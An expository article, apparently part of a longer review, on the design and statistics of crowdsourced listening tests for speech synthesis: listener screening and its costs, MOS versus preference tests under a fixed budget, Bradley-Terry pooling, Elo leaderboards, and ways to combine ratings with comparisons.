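CrowdMOS, a set of tools released in 2011 by Ribeiro, Florêncio and colleagues, screened crowdsourced listeners by rejecting those whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's. Buchholz and Latorre published *Crowdsourcing Preference Tests, and How to Detect Cheating* the same year. Carelessness is hard to spot in a preference test of similar systems, because an honest listener's choices can also look random.

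Most tests now include hidden questions with known answers. *SpeechOp* sometimes played the same clip twice and discarded listeners who rated the match below 4 out of 5. In the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues, one of the two voices sometimes told the listener to choose it. Andreev and colleagues added four such questions to every 20 real ones. These checks made up between 11% and 17% of the questions in these studies and *SpeechSplice*, and they produce no data about the systems.

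Researchers often pay for discarded answers too. *SpeechSplice* paid in full for ten submissions that it had to exclude because of its own configuration error. The $640 test costs about $820 if 13% of the questions are checks and the researcher discards 10% of the paid sessions.

Cheaper listeners may not save money if their answers are less reliable. Lechler and colleagues got stable MUSHRA results from about 15 responses per item on Prolific but needed about 25 on Mechanical Turk. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) asked crowd workers what pay they would accept to take part in long-running studies, and the averages were about $13 an hour on Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka. At those rates, a stable result would cost about twice as much on Mechanical Turk as on Prolific if each response took the same time.

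Screening listeners before the test adds to its cost. Chiang and colleagues tested 90 Mechanical Turk workers with ten pairs each, playing 1,800 clips to find 29 good listeners. In *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026), each person who passed could do up to eight rating jobs, which spread the cost of screening. Listeners had to pass the screening again every hour, including a check that they were wearing headphones.

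But several jobs from one person carry less information than the same jobs from several people. Suppose that recruiting and screening a listener costs as much as s judgments, and that differences between listeners make up a share ρ of the variance. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when each listener makes

m = √(s(1 − ρ)/ρ)

judgments. If screening costs as much as ten judgments and ρ is 0.2, the best number is only about six. When every listener judges all the systems, leniency cancels and only differences in taste remain. If those make up 5% of the variance, the best number is about 14.

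### One budget of 12,000 clips

Suppose a researcher can play at most 12,000 clips to listeners, which is enough for 12,000 ratings or 6,000 comparisons. The table compares the two tests for different numbers of systems. The last two columns give the smallest gap between two systems, in MOS points, that each test has an 80% chance of detecting. The assumptions are that judgments are independent, ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each comparison is as noisy as two ratings.

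| Systems | Pairs | Ratings per system | Comparisons per pair | Detectable gap, MOS | Detectable gap, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,400 | 600 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 190 | 600 | about 32 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

If the total number of judgments is fixed, going from two systems to twenty cuts the ratings per system to a tenth and the comparisons per pair to less than a hundredth. With 32 comparisons per pair, a preference test can reliably detect the better system only if its true win rate is about 75% or higher.

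Speech developers do run tests with this few votes per pair. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a comparison of five text-to-speech models in which about 20 people cast just over 400 votes. The company's larger model beat its four rivals in 55% to 61% of their comparisons, but each percentage comes from only 28 to 47 votes, and none differs significantly from 50%. Against all four combined, the model won 97 of 165 comparisons, or 59%. If the votes were independent and listeners had no overall preference, a result this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that the model is better than its average rival, but it doesn't show which rivals the model beats.

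### How pooling recovers information

A Bradley-Terry model pools results more systematically. It gives each system a strength, θ, and assumes that the probability of listeners choosing A over B is

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

The model's predictions depend only on differences in strength. If B wins 58% of its comparisons with A, B's strength exceeds A's by ln(58/42), or 0.32. If C has the same advantage over B, it is 0.65 stronger than A, and the model predicts that C will win 66% of comparisons with A, even if no listener has compared the two.

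Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the listeners' choices most probable. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing AI answers to scientific questions, does this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Because the model doesn't allow for ties, *SciArena* counts each tie as half a win for each side.

Leaderboards usually multiply the Bradley-Terry strengths by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a 100-point lead means a win rate of 64%. The original Elo method adjusts two ratings after every result. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken chatbots, each model starts at 1,000, and a win over an equally rated opponent adds two points. The final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes, which doesn't affect a Bradley-Terry fit because it uses all the votes together.

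The gain from pooling is easy to calculate if the systems are nearly equal and listeners compare every pair equally often. To learn about A and B, the analyst can use their direct comparisons. They can also use C, by subtracting B's result against C from A's. This indirect route combines the noise of two sets of comparisons, so it carries half as much information as the direct one. With K systems there are K − 2 such routes, and the total is

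1 + (K − 2)/2 = K/2

times the information in the direct comparisons alone. For 20 systems, pooling makes the 31.6 comparisons per pair worth about 316.

| Systems | Comparisons per pair, after pooling | Detectable gap, comparison as noisy as two ratings | Detectable gap, noise per clip 0.62 of rating noise | Detectable gap, MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
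| 20 | 316 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The ratio of 0.62 is the rough estimate from the experiment with 27 singing systems. If it is right, a pooled preference test detects smaller gaps than an unpaired MOS test for two systems, and gaps of about the same size for five or twenty. If comparing samples does not reduce the noise, the MOS test detects smaller gaps in every row.

Pooling only partly removes the disadvantage of having many systems. When A is compared with C, the result also contains the noise of C's clip, which carries no information about A or B. For the same number of clips, the noise ratio at which the two tests are equally good therefore falls from 0.80 with two systems to 0.63 with five and 0.58 with twenty.

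### When one strength is not enough

Pooling assumes that a single strength explains a system's results against every opponent. Suppose system A has a clear voice but poor intonation, B has good intonation but an unclear voice, and C is noisy. Listeners may choose A over C by a wide margin because the noise stands out, yet prefer B when they hear it next to A. The indirect evidence from comparisons with C would then be misleading, and collecting more of it would not help.

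Strengths also depend on the text the systems read. In the study of Indian languages by Anand and colleagues, Speech 2.8 HD came fifth of seven overall but first on the deliberately difficult "stress test" sentences. It scored 1,011 on text with numbers and symbols written out as words, and 958 on text that contained the symbols. A single overall strength averages over such differences, so it depends on the mixture of sentences. Strengths also depend on the question asked, so the customer-service systems that Girard and colleagues tested would need one set of strengths for human-likeness and another for preference.

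An analyst can check the assumption by comparing each pair's observed win rate with the model's prediction. But with 32 comparisons per pair, the standard error of a win rate is about nine percentage points, so checking a single pair would reveal only large discrepancies. Checking all 190 pairs together is more sensitive. A researcher who cares about one pair in particular should collect enough direct comparisons to test it without the model.

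### How large preference leaderboards work

Anand and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems from 1,915 people, using 5,357 sentences in ten languages. Before training, candidates had to tell a clean recording from a degraded one, then justify their choices in a second test. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and refitted it to 500 bootstrap samples to get 95% confidence intervals. They rank one system above another only if its whole interval is higher than the other's.

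| Rank | System | Score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS | 1,129 ± 3 | 46,023 |
| 2 | ElevenLabs v3 | 1,056 ± 2 | 40,800 |
| 2 | Sonic 3 | 1,051 ± 3 | 33,795 |
| 4 | Bulbul v3 Beta | 1,022 ± 3 | 42,221 |
| 5 | Speech 2.8 HD | 994 ± 6 | 7,834 |
| 6 | GPT-4o mini TTS | 943 ± 4 | 15,207 |
| 7 | Indic F5 | 806 ± 3 | 42,130 |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because each rater made more than 60 comparisons on average and the bootstrap seems to have drawn individual comparisons instead of whole raters. Gemini's ±3 suggests this, since it is about what 46,023 independent comparisons would give. Doubling the intervals would leave the ranks unchanged, because neighbouring systems are at least 28 points apart, except for the tie for second place.

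The researchers also measured how many raters it took for the ranking to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the final leaderboard. It took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. This target is easier to meet with more systems, because swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a list of seven, which still passes, but to 0.90 in a list of five. They also found that about 1,000 different sentences were enough for a stable ranking of five or seven systems, and about 500 for three.

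A public leaderboard can run continuously. Artificial Analysis runs a Speech Arena, where visitors hear two anonymous systems read the same script and vote for one. On one of its leaderboards, every system copies the same eight voices, so that listeners are not simply choosing the voice they like. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a paper by the developer of one of the systems, reports the scores as of October 9, 2026. HeyGen Voice was first with 1,201 ± 17, and Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus was second with 1,182 ± 15.

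The paper adds that the leaderboard placed HeyGen Voice alone at the top. It would have tied with Qwen under the rule Anand and colleagues used, because the two intervals overlap. That rule is strict, but even a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10 if the errors in the two scores are independent. The 19-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

Some developers have given up MOS tests for comparisons of this kind. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives two reasons: MOS tests need highly trained listeners, and listeners apply the scale inconsistently. It compares StepAudio 2.5 with three commercial systems on 774 prompts and reports an overall win rate of 67.6%.

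The second reason is sound, but the first is less convincing because the team also put considerable work into its preference listeners. It screened them for sensitivity to small differences, kept the same group throughout, asked them to explain their choices, and stepped in when someone's answers deviated too far from the rest. This supervision costs money and can make listeners agree more than they would have on their own.

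### Testing fewer pairs

A researcher who only wants to know which new systems beat an existing one can compare each new system with that baseline and skip the other pairs. With 20 systems, there are 19 such pairs, so 6,000 comparisons provide 316 for each. This is just as precise as pooling all 190 pairs, and it doesn't depend on the one-strength assumption. But the new systems are never compared with each other, so estimating the difference between two of them does require that assumption, and the estimate is only as precise as one from 158 direct comparisons.

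The baseline should also be similar in quality to the new systems. In a Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate, so a comparison that one system wins 90% of the time provides only 36% as much information as an evenly matched one.

For the same reason, *MTalk-Bench* uses the votes received so far to choose pairs with similar Elo scores. MERGE-RANK needs fewer comparisons because it skips some pairs, but the MOS test was still more cost-effective in the singing experiment.

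Comparisons also make it easier to add new systems to an existing ranking. Because of the range-equalising bias, a researcher can't simply add a new MOS to an old list. Yasuda and colleagues sorted their 60 speech systems as two separate groups of 30, then merged the two rankings with new comparisons between the groups. The merge needed only 57 of the 900 possible pairs between the groups. The final ranking correlated at 0.943 with the order from an older MOS test.

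Sorting and merging took 44,396 comparisons, about a tenth of the number needed to give each of the 1,770 pairs the algorithm's maximum of 240. At the older MOS test's average of 227 ratings per system, 60 systems would have received about 13,600 ratings. The preference tests needed more than three times as many judgments and over six times as many clips.

Adding one system at a time could take far fewer comparisons. The researcher could compare the new system with the middle system of the existing ranking, then with the middle system of whichever half it falls in, and so on. Placing it among 60 systems would take at most six pairs, or 1,440 comparisons at 240 per pair. A mistake in the first pair would put the system in the wrong half of the ranking, so that pair should get the most comparisons.

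This kind of updating assumes that listeners' standards have not changed since the earlier tests. It also works best if the old and new systems speak the same sentences. Yasuda and colleagues had to use different sentences for some pairs because the systems came from different contests, and the effect of the sentence does not cancel out in those comparisons.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

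In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) propose a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so both kinds of answer help estimate the same item strengths. They tested it on simulated data with 100 items and a fixed budget.

When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the simulation chose items at random, mixing them brought no benefit. Accuracy improved at nearly the same rate with ratings, comparisons or both, though comparisons alone did slightly better. Mixing gave better results when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings and accuracy was measured by a correlation weighted towards the best items. The simulation collected the ratings first, then used them to choose mostly high-scoring items for comparison. In the most favourable case, the correlation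 rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

In that case, each rating had only two possible values, so it could not separate the best items, much as a five-point scale fails to separate excellent systems. The simulated items also fell into known groups, which the model could use, and a few were far better than the rest. Speech systems may not follow this pattern. But comparing two short clips should cost at most about twice as much as rating one, so comparisons may be better value in speech tests than they were in the simulation.

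Andreev and colleagues used both tests on real listeners but analysed the results separately. They first collected a MOS for each of several programs that reconstruct the high frequencies missing from recordings. In one condition, HiFi++ scored 4.44, SEANet 4.43, and the next program 3.82. They then ran a preference test between HiFi++ and SEANet, and listeners preferred HiFi++ (p = 0.003, without clustering by listener). Collecting ratings first saves money because the cheap ratings rule out the clearly worse programs and leave only one pair to compare.
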